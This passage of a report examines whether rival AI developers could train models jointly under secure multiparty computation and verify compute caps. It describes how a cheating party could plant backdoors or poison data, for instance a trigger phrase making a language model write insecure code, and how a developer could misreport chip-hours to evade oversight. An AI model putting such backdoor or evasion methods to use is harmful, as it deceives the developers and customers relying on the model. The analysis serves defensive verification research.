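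In *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) test attacks by a cheater who controls one of the training servers. The cheater can't read the data or the model, or alter the training data, and can only add chosen errors to the results of multiplications. The researchers trained small models, either logistic regressions (simple linear models) or two-layer neural networks, on standard datasets that included pictures of clothing, 20,000 shopping records and 20,000 hospital records.

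The cheater could plant a backdoor, which is a hidden flaw that makes the model give a wrong answer whenever the input contains a certain trigger. This worked almost 100% of the time. Average accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by at most 2.3% for the linear models and 4% for the neural networks. A developer whose joint model scored 2% lower than hoped would probably blame the data or the settings. In another experiment, the cheater succeeded every time in making linear models misclassify five randomly chosen test examples.

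The privacy results may worry AI developers more. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attacker could identify 3% of the hospital records used to train a linear model honestly, and 76% after tampering. Jagielski and colleagues report that tampering improved the attack by up to 40 times across models and datasets. A developer could use this to find out which documents its rival had trained on. The tampering could sometimes be noticed, though, because neural networks trained on the shopping records lost about 8% of their accuracy.

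The cheater could also recover whole pictures from the training data, with an average error of 1.7% of the brightness range for linear models. The attack destroyed the model, so everyone would know something had gone wrong. But in a passively secure protocol they might not know who did it, and a developer that only wanted the data might accept the risk.

In another experiment, five simulated parties each contributed 1,000 census records from a different US state, and the cheater tried to make the joint model worse for California. The neural network's accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points for California and 2.7 points for the other states. Birch could do something similar to a joint model that its competitor, Alder, needed for its own customers.

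For the harder-to-detect attacks among these, the deterrence factor ε in the earlier calculation of the gain from cheating is close to zero. Penalties can't deter cheaters who won't be caught, so the argument from reputation fails for the attacks where developers would need it.

How far the results carry over to large models is uncertain. Jagielski and colleagues simulated the protocol on a single graphics chip with unencrypted numbers, and used ordinary floating-point arithmetic where MPC would use fixed-point numbers. They don't expect this to matter much, and it probably doesn't. Model size is a bigger limitation. They designed their neural network backdoor for two layers, and modern language models have dozens or hundreds. They expect the attacks to work on larger models but have not shown this.

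SPDZ's tags would stop all of these attacks, because they all rely on adding errors that the tags would expose. Jagielski and colleagues also looked for defenses that need less computation. One option is to protect only the step that turns the model's raw scores into probabilities, which takes less than 1% of computing time in one existing system. This would block membership inference and some of the other attacks, but not the backdoors.

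Another option is to check a random sample of multiplications. If the cheater tampers with *m* of them and the other parties check a fraction *α*, the cheater escapes detection with probability (1 − *α*)^*m*. The backdoor in the clothing model involved about 1.5 million changes, so checking 1 in 50,000 multiplications would be practically certain to catch it. At that rate, a cheater who needed only 1,500 changes would be caught just 3% of the time. Nobody has worked out how to do such spot checks efficiently without revealing in advance which multiplications they will check.

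### What full malicious security costs

With tags, the developers do most of their arithmetic twice, once for the numbers and once for the tags, and need a more elaborate preparation phase. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) compares passive and malicious security directly, using the same software library for both. The task was to check how reliably a small image classifier, with five layers of 256 units, gives the same answer when someone alters the image slightly. This isn't training, but it involves similar arithmetic. Switching from passive to malicious security increased the running time from 183 to 586 seconds, not counting preparation. The data sent rose from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes.

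Malicious security made the computation about three times slower and required almost nine times as much communication. But the general-purpose malicious version was 136 times slower than a passively secure program written specially for this task, which needed only 4.3 seconds and 113 megabytes. A specialised malicious version would probably do much better, but it doesn't exist yet.

Most recent research on private deep learning offers only passive security, meaning it assumes that every party follows the protocol. *Scalable Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training over Z2k via RMFE-Based Packing* (2026) presents a way for many parties to train a network together, but it has only passive security and requires an honest majority. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same assumptions in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*. They note that most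 existing protocols support at most four parties. An earlier protocol for larger groups ran out of memory when they used it to run VGG16, an image-recognition network from 2014, even without having to train the network.

Most systems for privately running transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are also passively secure, according to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026). Their reported running times should not be compared directly, according to the same paper, because some systems are fast by relying on a helper who must not collude with anyone, and some publications leave out the preparation phase.

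Older figures give a rough idea of how much slower maliciously secure training is than ordinary training. A single H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed does about 2 × 10^14 multiplications per second, along with as many additions. In the 13 milliseconds that SPDZ took in 2012 to prepare one multiplication, the chip would do 2.6 trillion. Even excluding preparation, the chip is 10 billion times faster than SPDZ.

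Zheng and colleagues give a second data point from 2019. They estimated that four organisations would need three months to train a linear model with 90 features on 400,000 records using SPDZ and a standard training method. One pass through these data takes roughly 2 × 10^8 FLOP, which an H100 does in less than a microsecond. Unless the training took a great many passes, this is again a factor of a trillion or more. (Helen brought the time down to under three hours, but with a method that works only for linear models.)

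Suppose developers would accept a tenfold slowdown, so that the 29-day run described at the beginning would take 290 days. On the 2012 figures, SPDZ would still be about eleven orders of magnitude too slow. Protocols and hardware have improved since. If they have made SPDZ 100,000 times faster, which is a generous guess, it is still six orders of magnitude too slow. At that speed, hardware that could train a frontier model in a month could jointly train only a very small language model in the same time, with about 10 million parameters and 6 billion training tokens.

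Faster chips alone would not close this gap, because the developers also have to exchange so much data. In a small example from *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026), three computers trained a biomedical model together in about 1,200 seconds over a connection of 5 gigabits per second, and in about 2,700 seconds at 1 gigabit per second.

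For a model with 400 billion parameters, the amount of data to exchange becomes unmanageable. Suppose that Alder and Birch train it on 4 trillion tokens, in 250,000 steps. The weights change at every step, so with the triple method they have to reveal a freshly masked copy of every weight each time. At 8 bytes per weight, this comes to 3.2 terabytes per step, or 800,000 terabytes in total, which would take 40 years to send at 5 gigabits per second. Dedicated fibre between two data centres could be hundreds of times faster, but this estimate leaves out the preparation, the tag checks and all the intermediate results for every token, which would add far more.

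Standard SPDZ doesn't identify the cheater, and doing so adds overhead. Damgård and colleagues knew it was possible, but not how to do it without making the protocol less efficient for large groups. Wang and colleagues describe their protocol as slightly less efficient than SPDZ, but they tested it only on running models that were already trained, and it depends on the third party following the rules.

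MPC could still work for small computations. If adding up chip-hours and comparing the total with a cap takes a few thousand multiplications, even the 2012 version would finish in about a minute.

### Trusted hardware as a cheaper substitute

Developers who want to train a large model together may have to replace some of the cryptography with trusted hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE), the technology behind Confidential Computing, is a protected area of a processor that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor encrypts any data that leave this area. It also uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a report on which program is running, which is called attestation. Alder sends its encrypted data only after checking the signature and confirming that Birch's machine is running the agreed training program.

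Inside the processor, the program works on unencrypted data at close to normal speed. Most of the slowdown occurs when several chips work together, because they have to encrypt everything they send each other. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) measured this with up to four GPUs that train on different pieces of data and regularly combine their results. With four GPUs, training took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.64 times as long in the worst case. Sending the data in larger chunks reduced the slowdown to about threefold.

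An overhead of a factor of 3 is far more practical than a factor of a million. The overhead may be higher on large clusters, because the number of encrypted transfers grows with the number of chips, and a frontier run uses thousands of them. But Nvidia's newer chips can encrypt the links between GPUs in hardware, which should reduce the overhead.

In return, the developers have to trust the manufacturer to design the chip without serious flaws, keep its signing keys secret, and never certify a fake chip, even if its government demands it. Two American companies might trust Nvidia, but a Chinese developer would have good reason not to, and an American developer would probably distrust chips from Huawei.

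They also have to trust that the owner of the machine can't break into it. Designers of TEEs mostly had in mind cloud customers worried about hackers and dishonest administrators. Here the likely attacker is Birch itself, which owns the building, employs the technicians and can open the server whenever it likes. TEE.fail, an attack published by academic researchers in October 2025, used a cheap device placed between the processor and its memory to extract attestation keys from up-to-date Intel server processors. With such a key, Birch could sign reports that it was running the agreed program while it ran something else.

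The main drawback of TEEs compared with SPDZ is that nobody can calculate the risk. The chance of forging a SPDZ tag is 1/*p*, whatever the cheater's budget, but the chance that Birch has broken its own hardware depends on how good its engineers are. If they succeed, Alder may never find out. Developers could run a passively secure protocol inside TEEs, so that Birch would have to break its hardware before it could tamper with anything, and even then it would see only its own shares. But even a passively secure protocol is far too slow to train a frontier model.

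### Do the lattice results of November 2026 affect SPDZ?

SPDZ's preparation phase depends on an unproven assumption, but its tags don't, because a cheater can do no better than guess the key. The encryption in the preparation phase relies on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors (LWE), in which an attacker has to find secret numbers from a long list of equations that are all slightly wrong. School algebra would be enough if the equations were exact, but the errors seem to make the problem very hard. LWE is closely related to finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids in hundreds of dimensions.

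For efficiency, Damgård and colleagues use Ring-LWE, a version of LWE in which the numbers are the coefficients of polynomials. This extra algebraic structure lets a single encryption hold about 12,000 numbers. The protocol of Wang and colleagues also uses lattice-based cryptography.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack, found by one of its AI models, on some problems of this kind. The attack needs a quantum computer and takes time *n*^O(log *n*) for polynomials of degree *n*, which grows much more slowly than the exponential time cryptographers had expected. Shortly before the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that, if the result was correct, Ring-LWE could "no longer be considered quantumly hard".

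However, the attack is far from usable in practice. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that use the affected encryption standards to do nothing for now. The attack beats older methods only for polynomials of extremely large degree, and the standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest version of the standards, but they expect the attack to improve.

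These assessments concern the standards, and nobody seems to have published an estimate for SPDZ's settings, so what follows about SPDZ is an inference. The two standards that CIRG examined keep the degree at 256 and become more secure by using more polynomials. The new attack's advantage grows with the degree, and SPDZ needs a high degree to pack so many numbers into one encryption. This suggests that SPDZ is more exposed to future improvements in the attack than the standards are. The attack applies to rings whose degree is a power of two. The original version of SPDZ used a degree of 12,000, which is not a power of two, but many modern implementations of homomorphic encryption use degrees that are, such as 16,384.

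CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that take slightly less than exponential time. These might matter sooner because they run on ordinary computers, so nobody has to build a large quantum computer first.

If someone did break the encryption, the damage would depend on when they did it. During the run, Birch could recover the secret key from the preparation phase and forge any tag. After the run, forging tags would be pointless, but Birch could still decrypt the old triples and combine them with the differences that the developers revealed during training to recover Alder's data. Birch could therefore store all the messages now and wait for better attacks. How serious this threat is depends on how long the data must stay secret. Most training data will probably be worth little to a competitor in 15 years, but medical records would still be sensitive.

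Developers who worry about this can change the preparation phase and keep the rest of SPDZ. They could produce the triples with oblivious transfer, an older technique that doesn't need homomorphic encryption, or switch to lattices without the extra structure. Anthropic reported no improved attacks on mainstream systems that use these unstructured lattices, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. But unstructured lattices are less efficient, so they would add work to the most demanding part of SPDZ.

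## What can a party still do while following the protocol?

SPDZ's tags protect a number only once the developers share it. Before that, each developer decides alone what to enter and can swap in different data, which cryptographers call input substitution. Suppose Alder and Birch had enough computing power to train a model together with full malicious security. Birch could still leave out its best documents, replace them with rubbish, or add a few thousand that it wrote to influence the model. If it then followed every step of the protocol, all the checks would pass, and Alder would receive a model computed correctly from the wrong data.

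A trusted party would allow this too, so better cryptography is not enough. The developers need information from outside the protocol, a limit on how much one input can affect the result, or a reason for Birch to be honest.

### What Helen's commitments do

Helen shows the problem clearly because it is strict about everything else. Besides the banks, Zheng and colleagues considered a healthcare provider that wanted to predict flu outbreaks using data from seven medical organisations.

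Helen doesn't process raw records inside the protocol. A bank with a table of customer data, *X*, and a list of outcomes, *y*, first computes two summaries on its own machines:

*A* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *ρI*)⁻¹ and *b* = *X*ᵀ*y*,

where *ρ* is a public constant and *I* is the identity matrix. With 90 features per customer, *A* has 90 × 90 entries and *b* has 90, whether the bank has a thousand customers or a million. This is a large part of why Helen takes hours where standard training with SPDZ would take months.

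The bank encrypts both summaries, sends them to all the others, and proves in zero knowledge that it knows their contents. This proof prevents it from copying a rival's encrypted summaries and submitting them as its own. The encryptions also commit the bank to the values inside. In each of ten rounds, the bank uses *A* and *b* to adjust the shared model, which stays encrypted, and proves that it used the committed values, so it cannot use one dataset in the first round and another in the fifth.

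The bank also has to prove that *A* has the right mathematical form. But this only shows that *A* could have come from some dataset, and the bank can still choose which one.

A little bad data can ruin a linear model. Suppose two banks predict a risk score *y* from a single feature *x* using *y* = *wx*. The standard least-squares method gives *w* = Σ*xy*/Σ*x*². The honest bank has 100 records with *x* = 1 and *y* = 2, so *w* = 200/100 = 2. The other bank adds one false record with *x* = 10 and *y* = −20. Now *w* = (200 − 200)/(100 + 100) = 0, and the model predicts a score of 0 for everyone.

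Zheng and colleagues suggest checking that all inputs lie within certain intervals. If *x* can't exceed 2 and *y* can't go below −4, the cheater in this example needs 25 false records instead of one, which is still very few for a bank with 100,000 customers. Zheng and colleagues also suggest cross-validation, which tests the model on data held back from training and can identify parties whose data don't improve it.

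### Poisoned data and backdoors

Data poisoning means entering data to make a model misbehave. A poisoner may want to make the whole model worse, change its answers to a few chosen questions, or plant a backdoor. The tampering attacks that Jagielski and colleagues tested did similar damage by changing multiplications. SPDZ's tags would expose those changes, but they don't expose poisoning, because a poisoner changes only the data and every tag is still correct.

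*SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) describes a simulation in which one malicious data owner out of 20 planted a backdoor in a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. This owner took 100 pictures of a 1, turned the top left pixel of each white, and labelled them as 7s. The jointly trained model then read every 1 with a white pixel in that corner as a 7. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 99%, so the other 19 owners would have had no reason to suspect anything.

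Malicious security did not stop the attack. In another experiment, ten owners trained a neural network on pictures of clothing, using a maliciously secure protocol run by four servers. One owner with poisoned data could again make the model classify T-shirts as trousers in 100% of the test cases that contained the trigger.

In a language model, the trigger could be an unusual phrase and the misbehaviour could be writing insecure code. Birch could then secretly trigger that misbehaviour in a model that Alder was selling to its customers. If the developers pooled their documents, Alder could at least search Birch's for suspicious ones, but MPC hides them from Alder.

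### Limiting the influence of each contributor

Chaudhari and colleagues' proposed defence, SafeNet, combines trained models instead of data. Each owner trains a model on its own data, holding back a tenth for testing. The owners secret-share their models and test data among the servers. Inside the protocol, the servers run every model on everyone's test data and discard those with low accuracy. To answer a question, they take a majority vote of the remaining models, so a poisoner controls only its own model's vote.

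How many poisoners can such a vote withstand? Suppose *t* of *m* owners are malicious and each honest model is wrong with probability *p*. The honest models then cast about (*m* − *t*)(1 − *p*) correct votes, and this has to be more than *m*/2. Solving for *t* gives

*t* < *m*(1 − 2*p*)/(2(1 − *p*)).

With 20 owners and an error rate of 10%, the limit is 8.9 poisoners, so the vote can withstand eight if the honest models make their mistakes independently. The experiments went slightly better, as the backdoor in the digit model never worked with up to nine of the 20 owners poisoned. SafeNet was weaker when the attacker picked pictures that were already difficult for honest models, and a single poisoner then succeeded 21% of the time.

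SafeNet also made training much faster, because the owners did most of it outside the protocol. For the clothing network, time inside the protocol fell from nearly four hours to six minutes. But each prediction took 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5, since the servers had to run every model. Accuracy also falls when the owners have very different data. On a set of small colour photographs, SafeNet was 62.8% accurate, but the accuracy it could guarantee was 51.9% with one poisoned owner and 39.8% with two.

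SafeNet has bigger problems when the parties are AI developers. With two developers, the formula gives a limit below one, so the vote can't withstand any poisoner. With three, a poisoner can swing the vote whenever either honest model is wrong. If each honest model is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the vote is only guaranteed to be right 81% of the time, which is worse than using one honest model alone. SafeNet also loses the verification benefit of joint training, because Alder no longer takes part in Birch's training and has to trust Birch's account of it.

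*Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) limits each contributor's influence during training. Each participant computes an update to the shared model from its own data. A randomly chosen committee then combines the updates under malicious security, using a rule that limits the effect of outliers. This took about 46 seconds of processor time per round for 1,000 participants and a model with 100,000 parameters. Participants also prove that their updates are well formed, but not that they computed them from real data. If most of a thousand participants are honest, a random committee probably has an honest majority, but six AI developers are too few for random selection to help.

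### Tracing a bad output to its source

Developers who can't keep poisoned data out of training may still be able to trace it later to the party that supplied it. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama et al., 2024) starts from a single wrong answer by the finished model and compares its gradient with those of the training examples. An example's gradient is the direction in which the model's weights would move to fit that example better. If a poisoned example caused the wrong answer, its gradient should point in nearly the same direction as the wrong answer's gradient.

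During training, UTrace saves compressed gradients of all the training examples at several snapshots. When someone reports a wrong answer *ẑ*, it gives each training example *z* the score

*s*(*z*) = Σₜ *η*ₜ cos(*g*ₜ(*z*), *g*ₜ(*ẑ*)),

where *g*ₜ is the gradient at snapshot *t*, *η*ₜ is the size of the training steps at that point, and the cosine is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. An owner's score is the average of its *k* highest-scoring examples. Averaging over everything would hide the poison. If an owner has 5,000 examples, of which five are poisoned and score 0.9 while the others score about 0, the overall average is 0.0009, but the average of the top five is 0.9.

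An earlier method removed the influence of one owner's data at a time and checked whether the wrong answer disappeared. Two poisoners can defeat this by entering the same examples, because removing either owner's data leaves the other's copies in place. UTrace scores each example separately, so copies don't hide one another. Rose and colleagues tested it on ten attacks, with models that classified images, malware and film reviews. There were usually ten owners, one to four of whom had poisoned data. They report that UTrace works even when poisoned examples are rare and split among several owners.

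If tracing works, a poisoner has some chance of being caught and penalized. But UTrace assumes that most owners are honest, so it isn't designed for two rivals. It also assumes that the people who report the model's wrong answers are honest, since a false report could incriminate an innocent owner. A high score doesn't show intent, because Birch may have planted the poison or unknowingly copied it from a website that someone else had poisoned.

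A suspect could also hand over a cleaned-up dataset when the investigation starts. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called Arc that prevents this. During training, Arc creates a short cryptographic receipt that ties the model to the data used. When somebody uses the model, Arc adds the question and the answer to the receipt, and the user keeps it. The user can later request an audit, for example to find out which contributor's data influenced the answer. The data owners then enter their data again, and Arc checks that data against the receipt before it computes anything. If someone sabotages the audit, the protocol identifies the culprit.

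Checking inputs against commitments used to take up much of the time in such audits. Lycklama and colleagues made this step up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives they compared it with. But the owners have to keep their data for as long as an audit is possible, and privacy laws may require them to delete some of it. UTrace avoids this problem by saving gradients during training. Arc also can't correct a false dataset, although it stops Birch from swapping that dataset for an innocent one later.

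### What researchers added in 2025 and 2026

Recent defences filter out harmful contributions better than earlier ones. Earlier systems for secure federated learning, in which many clients send updates to a shared model, mostly used simple checks, such as whether an update was too large. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) instead tests each client's update on other clients' private data, inside an MPC protocol, and weights the update according to the result. Against attackers who knew how the defence worked, this did up to 50% better than existing methods. But *SLVR* assumes that only a small share of clients are corrupt, for instance 10%, and a single cheater among six developers would exceed that share, at 17%.

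A party can still choose its own input. In *Giskard* (2026), participants report whether their own value for each model parameter is at or below a public threshold, entering 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a malicious participant enters a 7, the ideal functionality replaces it with 0, but it accepts any 0 or 1, whether or not it is true. A lie can therefore do only limited damage in each round, but the protocol doesn't detect it.

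Other papers narrow their claims. *HE-OFT* (2026), a method for adapting a model jointly while the data stay encrypted, proves that if the server is honest, clients who deviate from the protocol can't learn an honest client's data. It explicitly does not claim that the result is correct when clients deviate. *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) excludes forged data from its threat model and notes that related work does the same. *Distributed HDMM* (2025), which computes statistics from private data, counts changing one's input as malicious behaviour and turns to separate input-validation methods to address it.

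### Having someone else sign the data

An outside party that knows the data can vouch for it. Suppose a hospital sells Birch a million medical records. The hospital commits to the file, signs the commitment together with Birch's name and the date, and gives Birch the signature. When Birch enters the file into joint training, the protocol checks that the file matches the commitment and that the signature is valid. If either check fails, the protocol rejects the file. Cryptographers call such data authenticated inputs.

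The agreed function now includes the check, so malicious security protects the check like any other step. Birch can't alter any record without forging the hospital's signature. The name and date stop Birch from passing off another company's file or last year's as the right one.

Lycklama and colleagues mention an existing use of the same idea, in which a regulator signs a commitment to a model it has certified. Users can then verify that their private predictions came from that model and not from a cheaper or less fair one. Checking a large dataset against its commitment inside the protocol could be slow, so Arc's faster method would presumably help here too.

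But with a signature, the other parties have to trust the hospital instead of Birch. The signature proves that the hospital signed the records, but the records may still be wrong. If Birch bribes a hospital employee, or a thief steals the signing key, the protocol will accept false data. Rivals would also have to agree on who signs. A Chinese and an American developer would probably find it as hard to agree on an auditor as on a chip manufacturer.

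Much of the data that AI developers use has no suitable signer. If Birch collected its text from the web, nobody else knows exactly what it collected. An auditor could inspect the text before signing, but the auditor would have to see what Birch wants to keep secret, and might easily miss a hundred poisoned documents among billions.

Signatures also don't stop Birch from leaving files out. If it has five signed files, it can enter only the three least valuable. To prevent this, the signer would have to sign a complete list of Birch's files, which it can only do if it knows about all of them.

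### When does a false input pay?

Birch might not want to enter false data, because it would then get a wrong answer too. *Non-cooperative computation* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 2005) studies when this is enough to keep parties honest. In its model, several parties give their inputs to a trusted centre, which computes a function and announces the result, so a party can cheat only by lying about its input. Each party wants above all to know the correct answer, and second, for the others not to know it.

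For example, suppose Alder and Birch want to know how many times hackers tried to break into their systems last month. Alder counted 40 attempts and Birch counted 25, so the true total is 65. Birch reports 5 instead, and the centre announces 45. Birch knows that it left out 20, adds them back and gets 65. Alder believes the total is 45 and may spend too little on security. The trick works whatever Alder's number is, because the true total is always

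announced total − false input + true input.

Birch therefore loses nothing by lying about a sum, and it gains an advantage over Alder.

Other questions give different results:

| What the developers compute | Can Birch lie and still be sure of the answer? |
|---|---|
| The total number of attempts | Yes, by adding back what it left out |
| Whether the total is odd or even | Yes, by reporting a number that is off by one and reversing the answer |
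| Whether anyone has had a break-in | Yes, if Birch has had one, because it already knows the answer |
| Whether most of three developers have had a break-in | No |

In the last case, Birch has had no break-in but says that it has. If the centre announces "yes", one or both of the other developers may have had one. The true answer is "no" if only one did and "yes" if both did, so Birch can't tell which answer is true.

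Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that, for functions whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no, honesty is an equilibrium exactly when the function is neither reversible nor dominated. Honesty is an equilibrium if nobody gains by lying when everyone else is honest. A function is reversible if one party can always flip the result by changing its input. It is dominated if some party has an input that settles the result whatever the others enter, while its other input could lead to a different result.

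The proof covers the three things Birch can do with the announced answer after lying: accept it, reverse it or ignore it. Reversing it always gives the right answer only if the function is reversible. Ignoring it works every time only if Birch's true input already settles the answer, and accepting it works every time only if the lie made no difference.

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by computing a different function. According to Shoham and Tennenholtz, the median of three or more numbers gives everyone a reason to be honest if the numbers are independent, while the maximum and minimum do not. A threshold can also work. Suppose Alder and Birch compute only whether their attempts total more than 60. If Birch had 25 attempts, it needs to know whether Alder had more than 35. If Birch reports 5 instead, it learns only whether Alder had more than 55, which is less useful to it. This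 stops working if Birch alone had more than 60 attempts, because it already knows the answer.

Small payments can get developers to report truthfully in some cases. Suppose the centre pays every developer that reports a break-in. A developer that has had one now loses money by hiding it. One that hasn't could falsely report a break-in to get the payment, but the announced answer would then always be "yes" and it would learn nothing about the others. It tells the truth as long as it values that knowledge more than the payment. Payments can't secure truthful reports for reversible functions if the inputs are independent. If the inputs are correlated, perhaps because the same hackers attack everyone, the centre can pay for reports that fit the others' reports, and this can secure truthful reports for any yes-or-no function.

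*Sharing Information with Competitors* (2018) studies rewarding parties with information instead of money, so different parties can receive different answers. In joint training, a developer that contributed poor data might receive a poorer model, but the protocol would need a reliable way to measure data quality.

None of this strictly requires a trusted centre. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* shows that self-interested parties can compute any yes-or-no function that passes Shoham and Tennenholtz's test by exchanging messages. However, *Data Curation from Privacy-Aware Agents* (2022) mentions a proof that no such method can have a limit on its running time that everyone knows in advance. If the parties knew which message was the last, they would have no reason to send it. The same paper cites work that extends the theory to groups who lie together, a problem developers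 would also have to worry about.

Nobody seems to have worked out the theory for training a large model, but the example of the sum suggests what could go wrong. Birch could hold back its best data, receive the joint model, and then privately train it further on those data. Birch would end up with roughly the model that honest joint training would have produced, while Alder would have a worse one. Planting a backdoor is even easier, because Birch doesn't need to correct the model afterward and only has to avoid the trigger.

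All these results also depend on what the parties want. McGrew, Porter and Shoham, in *Towards a General Theory of Non-Cooperative Computation*, proved that if each party cares more about keeping the others ignorant than about learning the answer, they have no reason to be honest when computing a yes-or-no function in which every input matters. Developers who are racing each other may well have these priorities for a joint model. A developer that has broken a compute cap has no use for the correct answer, since it already knows what it did and only wants the others to believe it complied.

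## Could developers jointly compute a compute total that all of them can trust?

A developer that has broken a compute cap will enter whatever numbers make it look compliant, so a jointly computed total is only as reliable as the evidence behind each developer's figures. The exception is a run that the developers carry out together, because they can all count its operations themselves.

### Counting the operations in a joint run

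In a joint run, all the developers know the training program and how much data each of them enters, so any of them can work out how many operations the run will take.

The usual estimate is 6 × parameters × tokens. For every token, the program multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens of training data, the run needs

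6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP,

or about 83 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those count.)

Nobody can secretly make the joint run bigger, because each multiplication of two secret numbers in SPDZ uses up a triple that the developers prepare together. Extra multiplications would require everyone to help prepare more triples.

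An agreement would have to specify which operations it counts, because 1.2 × 10^26 is the number in ordinary training, and the same training inside the protocol takes far more. That overhead also means developers could get this count only for very small models. The count covers only the joint run, not what Birch does with its other chips.

### Adding up private records

Since most training will stay outside any protocol, the developers need a way to add up what they do separately. Suppose there is a third developer, Cedar, and the three have agreed to spend at most 40% of their combined computing on training. Each developer *i* enters two private numbers, its total chip-hours *H*ᵢ and its training chip-hours *T*ᵢ. The protocol computes whether

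5 × (*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃) > 2 × (*H*₁ + *H*₂ + *H*₃)

and announces only "yes" or "no". This function is an illustration, not a published proposal, but it would be cheap to compute, as it needs only a few additions and one comparison. The developers should fix the 40% in advance, because anyone who could repeat the computation with other thresholds would soon find out the exact share.

Here are their figures for a 30-day month, in millions of chip-hours. Each developer declares that it spent 35% of its computing on training, but Alder really spent 60%.

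| | Chips | Total | Declared training | Actual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 100,000 | 72 | 25.2 | 43.2 |
| Birch | 80,000 | 57.6 | 20.16 | 20.16 |
| Cedar | 60,000 | 43.2 | 15.12 | 15.12 |
| All three | 240,000 | 172.8 | 60.48 | 78.48 |

The true share is 78.48/172.8 = 45.4%, which is over the cap. The protocol computes 60.48/172.8 = 35% and outputs "no", which is correct for the numbers it received. Malicious security would not change this result. The 18 million chip-hours that Alder left out are enough for a run of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

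Alder could also have reported its training accurately and exaggerated its total. If it had claimed 95.4 million chip-hours instead of 72 million, the joint share would have been exactly 40%. The others could catch this lie more easily, because a month has only 720 hours and Alder would have needed 132,500 chips. Once inspectors have counted the chips, the protocol can reject any total above 720 hours per chip. But a chip count doesn't show how many of those hours went into training, so the others couldn't use it to catch the first lie.

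A measuring device in Alder's data centre could sign its readings, much as a hospital could sign its medical records, and the protocol would accept only signed readings as inputs. The other developers would then have to trust the device instead of Alder.

### Power meters

Baker and colleagues call the general method compute accounting. The verifier estimates how much computing a group of chips did, then checks how much of it the declared work accounts for, as in the earlier example of the 20,000 H100s. The method tracks chips rather than other resources because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that they are easy to hide.

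An electricity meter on each server's power supply can show when the chips are active, which is enough to count chip-hours, but it can't easily show how many operations the chips do. A chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, and the energy it needs per operation depends on the type of calculation, the clock speed and the cooling. When Meta trained Llama 3, the training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

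The verifier can instead start from the declared work and calculate how many chip-hours it should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

Suppose Alder declares a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s, which can each do about 3.6 × 10^18 operations per hour at peak speed. If the verifier assumes 50% utilisation, it calculates that the run took 20 million chip-hours. But if Alder achieved only 40%, the run took 25 million, and Alder can't account for the other 5 million despite being honest. If the verifier assumes 40% and Alder secretly achieves 50%, Alder has 5 million spare chip-hours, enough for another 9 × 10^24 FLOP that it doesn't declare.

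Baker and colleagues would assume a high but achievable utilisation and, if necessary, have the verifier help honest developers reach it. Rival developers may not want to help each other train faster. With more detailed measurements, the verifier could instead estimate the number of operations directly from the chips' power use, or check whether power use rises and falls in the pattern that the declared work should produce.

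The verifier has to trust that nobody has tampered with the meters or brought in power through an unmetered cable or generator, so the servers need seals, cameras and inspections. Alder has to trust that the meters aren't being used to spy on it. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the meters on site under Alder's supervision, and that Alder be allowed to examine a random sample of the meters for hidden functions.

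Ordinary electricity meters already exist, but verifiers lack suitable sensors for thousands of individual chips, tamper-proof server enclosures, and reliable estimates of how much power a given workload should use. Even a perfect chip-hour meter would only confirm Alder's total, *H*. To find out how much of *H* was training, the verifier needs evidence about the work the chips did.

### Signed logs from the chips

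Chips could keep their own records and sign them. Baker and colleagues think features inside the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current commercial GPUs have no trustworthy usage log. Whoever has full control of the computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters.

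As with TEEs, Birch and Cedar would have to trust the manufacturer, and Alder might extract the signing key. Baker and colleagues list several requirements that are still missing, including thoroughly vetted public designs for the security features and a way to check that a finished chip matches its design. Chipmakers would also have to adopt these designs, and developers might have to replace their current chips.

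Monfared and colleagues studied what an outsider can learn from a chip without trusting it or the computer it sits in. The outsider sends the chip a problem made from fresh random numbers, such as two large matrices to multiply, and times the answer. A chip busy with other work should take longer. Another test uses timing to estimate whether data are in the chip's fast memory or somewhere else. Monfared and colleagues present these tests as heuristic indicators, not proofs.

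Such tests might help confirm that chips Alder reports as idle really are idle, though this is an inference from how the tests work. They use power and computing time, and they can't show what a busy chip is working on.

### Taps on the network cables

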